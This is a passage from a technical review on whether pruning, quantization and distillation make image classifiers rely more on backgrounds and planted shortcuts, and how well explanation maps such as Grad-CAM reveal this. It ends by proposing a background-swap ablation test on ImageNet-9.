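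Grad-CAM is not complete, so this theorem doesn't cover it, but the method can mark a region that has no influence on the output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a variant of VGG16 on ImageNet so that it couldn't use the bottom of the image. Its last convolutional layer produces grids of 14 by 14 cells, and they masked the bottom nine rows by permanently setting every weight from those rows to the rest of the network to zero. The cells just above the mask still draw on some pixels lower in the image, so only the bottom 24% of the image had no influence. The network reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the mask.

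They tested it on 200 pictures that each showed two animals of the same kind, one in the visible part and the other mostly in the invisible strip. Half the pictures were composites of ImageNet photographs, and half came from an image generator. For each map, they took the square root of the summed squared scores in the invisible strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole image. A correct map would score 0, and a map spread evenly over the picture would score about 49%. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on the composites and 21.6% on the generated pictures. EigenCAM, the method that Rogers and colleagues used to compare quantized networks, averaged 51.7% and 55.8%, slightly more than an evenly spread map would score.

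The cause is the single weight that Grad-CAM gives each channel. Suppose a channel has two cells, and the network can't see the lower one:

| | Upper cell | Lower cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM: activation × average gradient | 1 | 3 |
| HiResCAM: activation × that cell's gradient | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM applies the average gradient, 1, to both cells, so the invisible cell gets the higher score. If both cells were visible to the network and both gradients were 2, the Grad-CAM scores would be 2 and 6. Software usually rescales maps before displaying them, which would make these two maps identical. A network could therefore stop using half its input without changing the displayed map.

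HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each activation by its own gradient, gave the invisible strip a score of exactly 0. It also left 61% of the image blank, including a large area that did affect the output, because the masked cells are computed from some of the same pixels as the visible ones.

Pruning also deletes weights, so it could cause a milder form of this mismatch between a region's influence and its score. The risk depends on the architecture. In a ResNet, every cell in a final channel has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging the gradients. Park and colleagues used VGG16 in their main experiments. In its standard form, VGG16 has dense layers after the last grid, like those in the masked network.

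### How much maps differ without compression

Two full-size networks that differ only in their random starting weights can also produce different maps. Black and colleagues either changed the random seed or removed one training example, and trained 200 networks for each type of change on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and on images of colorectal tissue. They then compared the networks' plain gradient maps. For reference, they compared the maps of different images within one network.

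| Dataset | What changed in training | Correlation: same image, two networks | Correlation: two images, one network | SSIM: same image, two networks | SSIM: two images, one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | random seed | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Fashion MNIST | one example removed | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Tissue | random seed | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Tissue | one example removed | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

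On Fashion MNIST, two networks' maps of the same shirt agreed no better than one network's maps of two different items. The tissue maps were much more stable, although both groups of networks were about 92% accurate. The Fashion MNIST figures call for some caution, because the correlation between one network's maps of different images rose from 0.61 to 0.90 between the two experiments, and differences in how the networks varied should have affected it less. Still, the contrast between the datasets suggests that researchers can't use the normal level of disagreement on one task as the baseline for another.

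The right control also depends on the type of compression. The closest control for a distilled student is a separately trained network, and for a pruned network it is a copy of the full network given the same extra training. Quantization without retraining involves no new seed, so differences between seeds can't have caused the drift in Rabbi and colleagues' EfficientNet-B0.

Black and colleagues infer from disagreement between maps that the networks reach their predictions by different processes. Their theorem weakens that inference, since gradients can differ completely while the labels depend on the same feature. They also did not alter the images to find out which parts each network used. The inference could still be right in many cases. Black and colleagues cite D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*,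 for the idea that the training data may allow many equally good solutions, each basing its predictions on different grounds.

Suppose $x_1$ marks a cow, $x_2$ marks grass, and the two always appear together in the training photographs. Models that compute $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ then give identical scores on those photographs. For a cow on a beach, where $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, their scores are 2, 0 and 1. The models rely on different parts of the input, so their maps should differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when equally good models disagree like this about correlated features, no ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete. A method that gave all three models the same map would be stable but wrong about at least two of them.

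The maps of full-size networks can disagree because the networks rely on different parts of the input, because their gradients are irregular, or both. Black and colleagues found that maps averaged over several networks agreed better than maps from single networks, and that agreement rose steadily with the number of networks averaged. Comparing the average map of several full networks with that of several compressed ones would remove some of the differences that depend on the random seed and show more clearly what compression does consistently.

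Maps of a single network also vary with the settings of the map method. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared maps for 1,735 ImageNet photographs and found that LIME's maps often changed with the random seed and the number of samples. Another method slides a grey or black square over the image and records how much the output drops. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all produced blank maps, because hiding so little of the ball hardly changed the output. For a ball 19 pixels wide, the marked region grew with the square until it was larger than the ball.

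Changing the square's width by one pixel left these maps looking almost the same, but an individual image's localization score typically varied by about 10% of the average. A study that uses a threshold to decide whether a map falls on the object could therefore report a change where a person would see none. Averages over many images varied less, so the problem mostly affects conclusions drawn from individual images, such as a photograph where the peak has moved off a bus.

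Some explanation methods can also hide a difference between models. Bansal and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist small adversarial changes. The average SSIM between the two models' plain gradient maps was 0.239. It rose to 0.377 when they kept plain gradients for the resistant model but used Guided Backprop, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, for the ordinary one. Smoothing the ordinary model's maps also raised the similarity, although neither network had changed. Deliberate manipulation can even alter a model's maps while leaving its predictions essentially the same.

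### Noise on the object and on the background

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) compared maps directly with how models behave when part of an image changes. They built a dataset called RIVAL10 from about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, including ships, birds, dogs and trucks, with an outline of the object in each. They added random noise to either the object or the background and measured accuracy. They tested about 5,000 photographs at seven noise levels with ten repetitions, for roughly 350,000 trials per model and region.

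Raw accuracy under background noise wouldn't be a fair comparison, because some models cope better with noise of any kind. The researchers therefore defined relative foreground sensitivity (RFS). If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the average of the two, then

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}.$$

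If a model has accuracy 0.5 under object noise and 0.7 under background noise, the gap is 0.2 and the average is 0.6. The largest gap possible at that average is $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$, and dividing the actual gap by it gives an RFS of 0.25. A model with accuracies of 0.85 and 0.95 has a gap of only 0.1, but its RFS is 0.5 because the gap can't exceed 0.2 at an average of 0.9. A positive RFS means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background, and a negative RFS means the opposite.

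The models included ResNets and vision transformers trained in several ways. The researchers kept each network's weights fixed and trained only a new final layer for the ten classes. All the models reached between 92% and nearly 100% accuracy, but their RFS varied widely. ResNets trained to resist adversarial changes had the lowest RFS, followed by a ResNet trained with SimCLR, a method that learns from images without labels. As the noise grew stronger, the transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object, while the ResNets' RFS stayed roughly constant.

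Grad-CAM showed little of this. Moayeri and colleagues kept the pixels that scored above half the maximum and measured their overlap with the object's outline, which was similar on average across models. In the appendix, they tried four other measures of how well the maps fit the object and still found no consistent separation between models. The adversarially trained ResNets had maps that fit the object well, yet they were the group most sensitive to the background relative to the object. The researchers tentatively conclude that a model whose map aligns with the object may not be highly sensitive to the object relative to the background.

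However, a low RFS can come either from sensitivity to background noise or from tolerance of noise on the object. Suppose two models both have an accuracy of 0.82 under background noise, but under object noise one scores 0.50 and the other 0.80. Their RFS values are 0.47 and about 0.05, although background noise leaves them equally accurate. The second model tolerates object noise better, which is a plausible effect of adversarial training. Still, a separate test makes real dependence on the background more likely. When the researchers replaced the background with plain grey, the adversarially trained ResNets and the SimCLR model lost the most accuracy.

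The size of the background could also have distorted the comparison, because equal noise per pixel adds up to more noise in a larger region. The researchers found nearly the same pattern when they equalized the total noise. The comparison is also limited because the Grad-CAM maps were made from clean photographs, while RFS measures behaviour on noisy ones, and because none of the networks was compressed. The study shows that maps can miss large differences between accurate models, but it didn't test whether a change in one model's map predicts a change in that model's behaviour.

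Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) found a different mismatch in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, using images in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image had two blocks stacked in random order, one with a handwritten digit that determined the class and one with a patterned square that was the same for every class. Gradient maps of ordinary networks marked both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks marked only the digit.

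A network can't classify these images accurately without the digit, so both kinds of network must have used it, but their maps differed. Shah and colleagues attribute the extra marks to "feature leakage", in which a gradient map highlights places where the useful feature appears in other training images. The map highlights the upper block even when it holds the patterned square, because that block holds a digit in half the images. The gradient may correctly show that small changes there would affect the score, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the network classified this image by its patterned square.

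Adversarial training therefore gave cleaner maps in this experiment and lower RFS in RIVAL10. The two studies used different images and map methods, so their combined results are only suggestive, but they give a reason to doubt that a compressed model with cleaner maps depends less on the background.

### When a map does reveal a shortcut

Maps agreed much better with behaviour when Moayeri and colleagues compared classes instead of models. They sorted photographs by how much higher the average map score was on the object than on the background, and inspected those at the bottom of the list. The maps marked water and coastline for ships, and twigs and bird feeders for birds, all of which are plausible shortcuts. The noise test supported this, since ships and birds were among the classes in which background noise often did more damage than object noise.

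Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how reliable this kind of detection is by adding shortcuts to training sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They trained other networks on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background.

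They tested whether each network relied on a planted feature by adding the feature to images that lacked it and counting how often the prediction switched to the associated class. A network counted as reliant if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every planted feature. They could then compare maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop with each network's known behaviour.

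The maps could reveal a visible feature, such as the tag or the stripes, when the researchers knew what to look for. They were less effective for the blurred background. A normal network's map of a tagged X-ray could also wrongly suggest that the network relied on the tag. A map that newly highlights a suspicious feature after compression is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on that feature, unless a behavioural test confirms it.

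One of their comparisons closely resembles a study of drift after compression. Using images without the planted feature, they compared the maps of networks that relied on the feature with those of normal networks. In the settings they tried, the maps did not reliably distinguish the two. Even a perfectly faithful map might show nothing unusual on an X-ray without a tag, because there is no tag to mark. Similarly, a compressed model could have come to respond strongly to a feature that is absent from the test photographs, and its maps could still be close to the full model's.

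The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with SmoothGrad maps or one of two other kinds of explanation, and rated how strongly they would recommend the classifier. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, none of the explanations helped participants detect the faulty models. With a warning, the researchers found evidence of a benefit only for a method that measures a model's response to concepts the user names in advance, and only for visible features.

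*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion. It proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task and argues that some may work even when nobody knows the shortcut beforehand.

For known and visible shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues recommend using images that contain the suspected feature and making maps for the class associated with it. If a compressed model's map moves from a cow to a fence, the useful next step is to collect photographs with fences, including some without cows, and compute maps for "cow" in the original and compressed models. If the fence stands out only in the compressed model's maps, that model may have come to rely more on fences to identify cows. Adding a fence to photographs that lack one, and comparing how much the "cow" score rises in each model, would show whether compression changed the model's behaviour.

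## Are compressed models more sensitive to irrelevant parts of the input?

Some compressed models respond more to irrelevant parts of the input than the full models do. The clearest cases involve training data that ties an irrelevant feature to a label. The compression method often matters more than the size of the compressed model. Much of the earlier research instead examined whether compression harms performance on some images or groups of people more than others.

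### Uneven harm from pruning

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for the images that pruning affects most. They trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet without pruning and 30 more at each of four pruning levels. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.68% to 72.60%. For each test image, they compared the most common label among the unpruned networks with that among the 30 networks at each pruning level. At 90% pruning, the two labels differed on about 10% of the images.

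Most of these images were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.81% of them correctly, compared with 76.75% of the whole test set. The researchers also asked 85 people to describe a sample of affected and unaffected images. Several objects with equally reasonable labels appeared in 59% of the affected images and 40% of the others. Labels that required a fine distinction, such as rock crab versus fiddler crab, came up in 44% of the affected images and 9% of the others. If pruning changes a network's answer from "canoe" to "paddle", its map may move to the paddle. If that map is compared with an outline of the canoe, the paddle is treated as background, although "paddle" is a reasonable answer.

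The losses also fell unevenly across classes. At 90% pruning, accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy, compared with 119 classes after 8-bit quantization. About 50 classes should pass the test by chance at the 5% significance level, which weakens the quantization result. Rounding to 16 bits, which should hardly change a network, produced 58 significant classes and 2,019 images with a changed label, compared with 5,136 such images at 90% pruning. Much of the disagreement between pruned and unpruned networks therefore probably comes from ordinary variation between groups of networks.

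Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, then examined harm to groups of people. They trained ResNet-18 networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the false positive rate, the share of people without blond hair whom the network called blond, rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women. Those are relative changes, and the underlying rates look rather different:

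| Group | False positives, full | False positives, pruned | Missed blonds, full | Missed blonds, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.93% | 1.39% | 62.65% | 67.9% |
| Women | 4.12% | 4.38% | 19.09% | 26.8% |

The men's false positive rate grew by half because it started below 1%. Total errors rose by nearly the same proportion in both groups (24.49% for men and 24.67% for women), so the harm differed between them more in the kind of error than in the amount.

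The pattern also doesn't look like a growing reliance on gender. A network that relied more on the rule "women are blond and men are not" should miss fewer blond women and produce fewer false positives among men. Both error rates rose instead, so a general loss of ability to recognize blond hair fits the results better than a greater reliance on gender.

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offered an explanation that doesn't involve shortcuts. If pruning changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\bar\theta$, the increase in average loss for a group $a$ satisfies

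$$R(a) \le \lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert\bar\theta-\theta\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(H_a)\,\lVert\bar\theta-\theta\rVert^2 + O\big(\lVert\bar\theta-\theta\rVert^3\big).$$

Here $g_a$ is the gradient of the group's loss with respect to the weights, and $\lambda(H_a)$ is the largest curvature of that loss.

Small groups tend to have large gradients. Training stops roughly where the gradient over all the data is zero, so if there are two groups, their average gradients must cancel when each is multiplied by the group's size. If one group has 90% of the images and the other 10%, the smaller group's average gradient is nine times as large. The curvature depends partly on how close the group's images are to the boundary between classes. Tran and colleagues measure this closeness by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. It is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%.

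Their experiments on photographs of faces fit this account. Pruning maintained or raised accuracy for the largest ethnic group (42% of the images) and sharply reduced it for the smallest (7%). The formula gives only an upper limit on the damage, and it works best for small changes in the weights, so it can't prove that a particular group will be harmed. But almost any change to the network can change the label it gives an image near the decision boundary, so uneven harm doesn't necessarily mean that the network has come to depend on the background.

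### Planted digits and swapped backgrounds

A direct test has to change an irrelevant part of the input and check whether the model's answer changes with it. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) pasted a handwritten digit into one corner of photographs of five kinds of wading bird, covering a sixteenth of each picture. Each digit matched one kind of bird in the training images, such as 0 for spoonbills and 1 for flamingos, but the digits were random in the test images.

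The teachers were ordinary ImageNet networks that had never learned the digits. The researchers distilled them into smaller students using photographs, adding a digit to none, half or all of them, and added digits to the same share of test images. One method matched only the teacher's outputs. Another, SubDistill, also matched the parts of the teacher's internal activations that matter most for telling the five birds apart. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 20%.

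| Teacher and student | Method | No digits | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, smaller ResNet18 | outputs only | 90.8 | 83.9 | 45.6 |
| ResNet18, smaller ResNet18 | SubDistill | 93.6 | 91.7 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet101, MobileNetV4 | outputs only | 90.0 | 62.7 | 32.0 |
| WideResNet101, MobileNetV4 | SubDistill | 96.8 | 92.7 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16, EfficientFormer | outputs only | 91.9 | 72.7 | 24.0 |
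| ViT-B/16, EfficientFormer | SubDistill | 96.4 | 92.1 | 58.3 |

The teachers scored at least 97% throughout, so these students were far more sensitive to the corner than their teachers were. A student can learn to rely on the digit even if its teacher ignores it, because the digit identifies the bird in the training images and the student can therefore use it to match the teacher's output.

Small size didn't force the students to use the shortcut, since the two ResNet18 students had the same architecture and teacher but differed by 41 points in accuracy when every image contained a digit. Chormai and colleagues don't report results for a full-size network trained on the images with digits. Such a network might well have learned to rely on the digits too, in which case the training data would be more to blame than compression. The results may also be better than an engineer would get in practice,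 because the researchers chose each method's settings using validation images with random digits.

In *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, Lee and Lee (2023) tested dependence on whole backgrounds with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out and pasted onto scenes of water or land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images break the usual pairing, for example by showing a landbird on water. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of bird and background that a network handles worst. The teacher was a ResNet-50 trained with group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group, and the students were ResNet-18 networks.

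| Network | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91.9 | 90.8 |
| Student, teacher's outputs only | 88.6 | 84.9 |
| Student, labels and teacher's outputs | 87.9 | 67.9 |
| Small network, group DRO without a teacher | 87.0 | 81.1 |
| Small network, labels only | 75.0 | 33.8 |

The distilled students seem more sensitive to the background than the teacher, but less sensitive than the same small network trained on labels alone. On the hardest group, both students did worse than the teacher, by 6 and 23 points, but far better than the label-trained network, which misclassified two thirds of the landbirds on water. Adding the labels to the distillation loss probably hurt because the labels match the background in 95% of the training images.

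The small network's score of 33.8% isn't good evidence about compression either, because full-size networks have the same weakness. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), an uncompressed network trained without any of the conflicting images reached only 38.4% on its worst group. When the researchers removed the background at test time, networks trained on the ordinary Waterbirds images scored close to 94%. These networks had learned to recognize the birds well, but misleading backgrounds still caused wrong predictions.

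The best test here found only a small effect for pruned image classifiers. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) put a small yellow square on most CelebA training photographs with a given attribute and on few without it (95% and 5% for smiling). In the test photographs, the square was equally common with and without the attribute. They measured bias amplification, which for smiling is the percentage of images classified as smiling that had the square, minus the percentage of images actually showing a smile that had it. A network unaffected by the square would score about zero. If those percentages were 70% and 50%, the network would score 0.20.

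All the networks, including the unpruned one, relied heavily on the square, and pruning increased the effect only slightly. The same was true when the researchers converted images to black and white instead of adding the square, although that cue covers the whole image and so doesn't test sensitivity to a region.

In tests without planted cues, Iofinova and colleagues found that bias amplification for gender and age rose slightly when they removed 90–95% of the weights, and more clearly above 95%. Adjusting the cutoff for each predicted attribute almost eliminated bias amplification at up to 90% pruning. Moving a cutoff doesn't change which features a network responds to, so a higher bias score can come from how readily the network predicts an attribute as well as from which features it relies on.

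Pruning can even reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut if the pruning rule is designed to do so. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2022) identifies training images that conflict with the shortcut and uses extra copies of them to choose which weights to keep. On handwritten digits with misleading colours, this method reached 93.41% accuracy on balanced test images, compared with 86.74% for the next best method. Standard pruning left a gap that the paper describes as unavoidable when the shortcut is strong. Colour isn't a region of the image, but the result is another reason not to assume that having fewer weights automatically makes a network rely on shortcuts.

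### Shortcuts in language understanding

Compressed versions of BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, show most clearly that accuracy can fail to reflect a model's use of shortcuts. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* measured accuracy on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and on HANS, a set of sentence pairs where superficial cues such as shared words lead to the wrong answer. Guessing on HANS gives about 50% accuracy.

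| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.2 | 59.8 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 84.4 | 55.5 |
| 60% of weights pruned | 83.4 | 52.8 |
| 28 of 144 attention heads removed, three versions | 84.0–84.2 | 53.7–55.5 |
| DistilBERT (distilled) | 82.3 | 51.2 |
| First six layers kept, no distillation | 80.8 | 51.6 |
| Six-layer model trained from scratch | 81.6 | 52.2 |

The models with fewer attention heads kept their MNLI accuracy but lost 4 to 6 points on HANS, a drop that ordinary test data alone would not have revealed. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the table doesn't show the spread, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

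The distilled model did about as badly on HANS as small models made without a teacher, which suggests that size matters more than distillation here. The researchers give distillation a larger role. They calculated how much accuracy each model loses between ordinary and misleading data, relative to BERT's loss, and averaged this over three tasks. The two distilled models scored 1.159 and 1.162, and the two small models without distillation scored 1.155 and 1.130. These differences are fairly weak evidence that distillation is to blame. Size can't explain everything, though, because removing only a fifth of the weights lowered the HANS score by 4 points.

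These results support the idea that compression can increase reliance on shortcuts without lowering ordinary accuracy. They don't transfer directly to irrelevant regions in images, because shared words contribute to the meaning of the sentences, while a digit in the corner of a bird photograph can be swapped without changing the bird.

### Compressed models that gain robustness

In early robustness tests, Hooker, Courville and colleagues found that pruned ImageNet networks were more sensitive than unpruned ones to blur, noise and fog, and more so at higher levels of pruning. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) suspected that this sensitivity came from the pruning methods used. They compared six methods on five convolutional networks, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes,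 and tested them on copies of its images with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion.

| Method | How it works | Accuracy on distorted images, compared with the full network |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | prunes a trained network once, then trains it further | lower, especially after heavy pruning |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | removes the smallest weights during training | lower, especially after heavy pruning |
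| Rewinding (two versions) | trains, prunes, resets the learning rate and sometimes the weights to an early stage, and repeats | moderately higher |
| Pruning at initialization (two versions) | never trains the weights, but searches a random network for the ones worth keeping | often much higher |

Rewinding and pruning at initialization both come from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small one that can perform as well by itself. Ordinary accuracy also rose slightly with rewinding, but with pruning at initialization it was sometimes a little below the full network's, so the gain in robustness can't simply reflect a better network.

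Rewinding repeats all of training after each round of pruning, and the uncompressed networks had no matching extra rounds. Some of rewinding's advantage could therefore come from the extra training. Extra training can't explain the gains from pruning at initialization, which leaves the weights untrained.

Other studies support the same conclusion. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) examines networks that are sparse throughout training and change which connections they use as they learn. With 10–50% of the connections missing, these networks could consistently outperform full networks on corrupted images and videos. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links large learning rates in ordinary training to both resistance to shortcuts and ease of compression.

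How a model was pruned and retrained is a better guide to whether the results are favourable than the percentage of weights removed. At the same sparsities, Diffenderfer and colleagues found both losses and gains, depending on the method. The contrast between Suwal and colleagues' sharper maps and Tan's corrupted ones suggests that retraining may affect maps in a similar way.

Spare capacity probably matters too, since a network much larger than its task requires can presumably lose many weights before its performance suffers. Diffenderfer and colleagues, whose task had only ten classes, saw larger gains from pruning at initialization in larger networks. Hooker, Courville and colleagues found that 90% pruning significantly affected two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes but nearly two thirds of the ImageNet classes.

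Details of the pruning method can also matter, even when the network design and dataset are the same. On CelebA, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues' networks lost accuracy at 90% pruning, while Iofinova and colleagues' networks matched or beat their unpruned versions at 99%. Both teams removed the smallest weights gradually during training. Iofinova and colleagues credit their longer training and their decision to rank weights across the whole network, whereas the earlier team pruned every layer by the same share. The ranking may matter more for networks that predict one attribute, because Iofinova and colleagues trained those for 20 passes through the data, not many more than the roughly 16 that the earlier team's schedule implies. But Diffenderfer and colleagues also ranked weights across the whole network, and their gradual pruning still reduced robustness to distortion.

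The tests on distorted images don't show which parts of the picture a network is sensitive to, because noise, blur and fog cover the object and the background alike. A network can resist noise well and still depend heavily on the background, as the adversarially trained networks in the RIVAL10 experiments seemed to do.

### Drift and sensitivity in the same models

Chormai and colleagues measured both attribution drift and sensitivity to an irrelevant region in the same distilled students. They divided each image into 16 patches and scored patch $p$ by how much the output changed when they replaced it:

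$$R_p(x) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p})$$

They painted ordinary patches a uniform colour and replaced the digit with a different one. They then correlated each student's patch scores with its teacher's across all test images that contained digits.

Students trained on images with digits agreed less with their teachers than students trained on clean images, and in the worst case the correlation was negative. Heatmaps from students trained to match only the teacher's outputs concentrated on the digit, while SubDistill's stayed mainly on the bird. Of the three methods compared, only SubDistill produced scores that still correlated positively with the teacher's after training on images with digits. In these students, drift from the teacher clearly occurred alongside reliance on the wrong area.

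This doesn't show whether drift in a Grad-CAM or LRP map would reveal the same reliance. The patch scores directly measure what happens when part of the image changes, so a student that depends on the digit must get a high score there, but a gradient-based map might not highlight it. The scores may also overstate the digit's importance relative to the bird's, because swapping the digit adds evidence for a different bird, while painting over a wing only removes evidence.

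Among pruning studies, *Can You Win Everything with a Lottery Ticket?* (Chen et al., 2022) comes closest to measuring both map shift and sensitivity to irrelevant input. According to Iofinova and colleagues, Chen et al. tested pruned networks for properties including robustness to changed data and interpretability, and found that networks pruned by lottery ticket methods matched or slightly outperformed full ones. But a pruned network can score well on interpretability even if its maps have moved, and changed data can mean much more than a changed background. Park and colleagues and Rabbi and colleagues measured how far maps moved after pruning and quantization, but they didn't vary the background separately from the object. Iofinova and colleagues added a yellow square to images, but they used predictions to analyze its effect and didn't compare maps.

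## How could an ablation test answer the question?

An ablation test could answer Reviewer 2's question by replacing only the background of each photograph and comparing how the full model, the compressed model and an uncompressed control respond. Comparing these responses with explanation maps for the same photographs would also show whether a shifted map goes with a larger response. Chormai and colleagues' experiment with planted digits came closest to this test but had no uncompressed control. The proposed test combines parts of published designs in a way that has not been tried.

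### What to measure

The test uses photographs that have an outline of the object and that all three networks classify correctly, so that wrong answers don't distort the maps. For comparison with a pruned network, the control gets the same extra training, data and image augmentation. For comparison with a distilled student, the control starts from new random weights. For post-training quantization, the full model can serve as the control.

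Let $M_f(x)$ be model $f$'s map for the true class of photograph $x$. Attribution drift is one minus the similarity of the two maps:

$$D(x) = 1 - \mathrm{sim}\big(M_{\text{full}}(x),\, M_{\text{comp}}(x)\big)$$

Let $s_f(x)$ be model $f$'s score for the true class, and let $x_1, \dots, x_K$ be copies of the photograph with the same object on $K$ new backgrounds. The background effect is the average drop in that score:

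$$B_f(x) = s_f(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_f(x_k)$$

Suppose the similarity of the maps is 0.7, so $D$ is 0.3. On the new backgrounds, the full model's score falls from 0.90 to 0.80, so its $B$ is 0.10. The compressed model's score falls from 0.88 to 0.70, so its $B$ is 0.18. The rise in $B$ is therefore 0.08.

The test needs more than one new background per photograph, because some backgrounds cause far more errors than others. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found a background from an insect photograph that made a network classify 52% of the other objects pasted onto it as insects. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background could make the network predict the background's class.

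The measurements allow two comparisons, and either could give a positive result without the other. If average $B$ is higher in the compressed model than in the control, compression has made the network more sensitive to the background. If $B$ rises more in photographs with larger $D$, a moved map gives some indication of which photographs that sensitivity increased in.

### A worked example

The first comparison doesn't require maps, so it can also use accuracy on the whole test set. This is a useful check because the photographs that all three networks classify correctly exclude any that a network gets wrong because of compression. The background may matter most in those excluded photographs. The numbers below are invented.

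| Network | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Compressed model | 89% | 74% | 15 |
| Uncompressed control | 90% | 79% | 11 |

The compressed model loses 5 points more than the full model, but the control loses 1 point from extra training alone, so the estimated effect of compression is 4 points.

To put an interval on that difference, score each photograph $i$ separately. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the compressed model labels the original correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $c_i'$ be the same for the version with a new background. With $u_i$ and $u_i'$ for the control, the extra loss on that photograph is

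$$d_i = (c_i - c_i') - (u_i - u_i').$$

Suppose there are 2,000 photographs, and $d_i$ is 1 for 12% of them, −1 for 8% and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.04, or 4 points, and the standard deviation is 0.445. The 95% interval is

$$0.04 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.445}{\sqrt{2000}},$$

which runs from about 2 to 6 points. With 400 photographs and the same percentages, it would run from −0.4 to 8.4, and the test couldn't rule out that compression had no effect. If each photograph appears on several backgrounds, $c_i'$ and $u_i'$ become averages over them. Photographs that share a new background aren't fully independent, so the calculation should also allow for that.

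This interval accounts only for the choice of photographs. Another pair of networks trained with different random seeds might give a different answer, so a claim about a compression method needs several full models, each with its own compressed version and control. If five such sets gave extra losses of 7, 1, 5, 2 and 5 points, the average would still be 4, but the 95% interval across training runs would be about 1 to 7 points. Testing more photographs in each run would do little to narrow that interval.

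Training those networks would probably take most of the computing time. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 networks on about a million altered photographs in roughly 86 hours on a single graphics processor.

### The ImageNet-9 backgrounds

Cutting out an object and pasting it elsewhere can itself cause errors, because the edges may be rough and the object no longer matches its surroundings. Xiao and colleagues designed ImageNet-9 to separate this damage from the effect of the background's content. The dataset sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), each with 450 test photographs. These broad classes suit a study of compression because pruned networks have particular trouble with fine distinctions, and confusing two dog breeds doesn't count as an error here.

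The researchers used only photographs with a single annotated box around an object. Inside the box, they used an algorithm called GrabCut to separate the object from its surroundings, and they removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. They then made seven altered versions of the dataset.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from another photograph of the same class |
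| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a photograph of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from the next class in a fixed order |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | covered with copies of a strip of background | unchanged |

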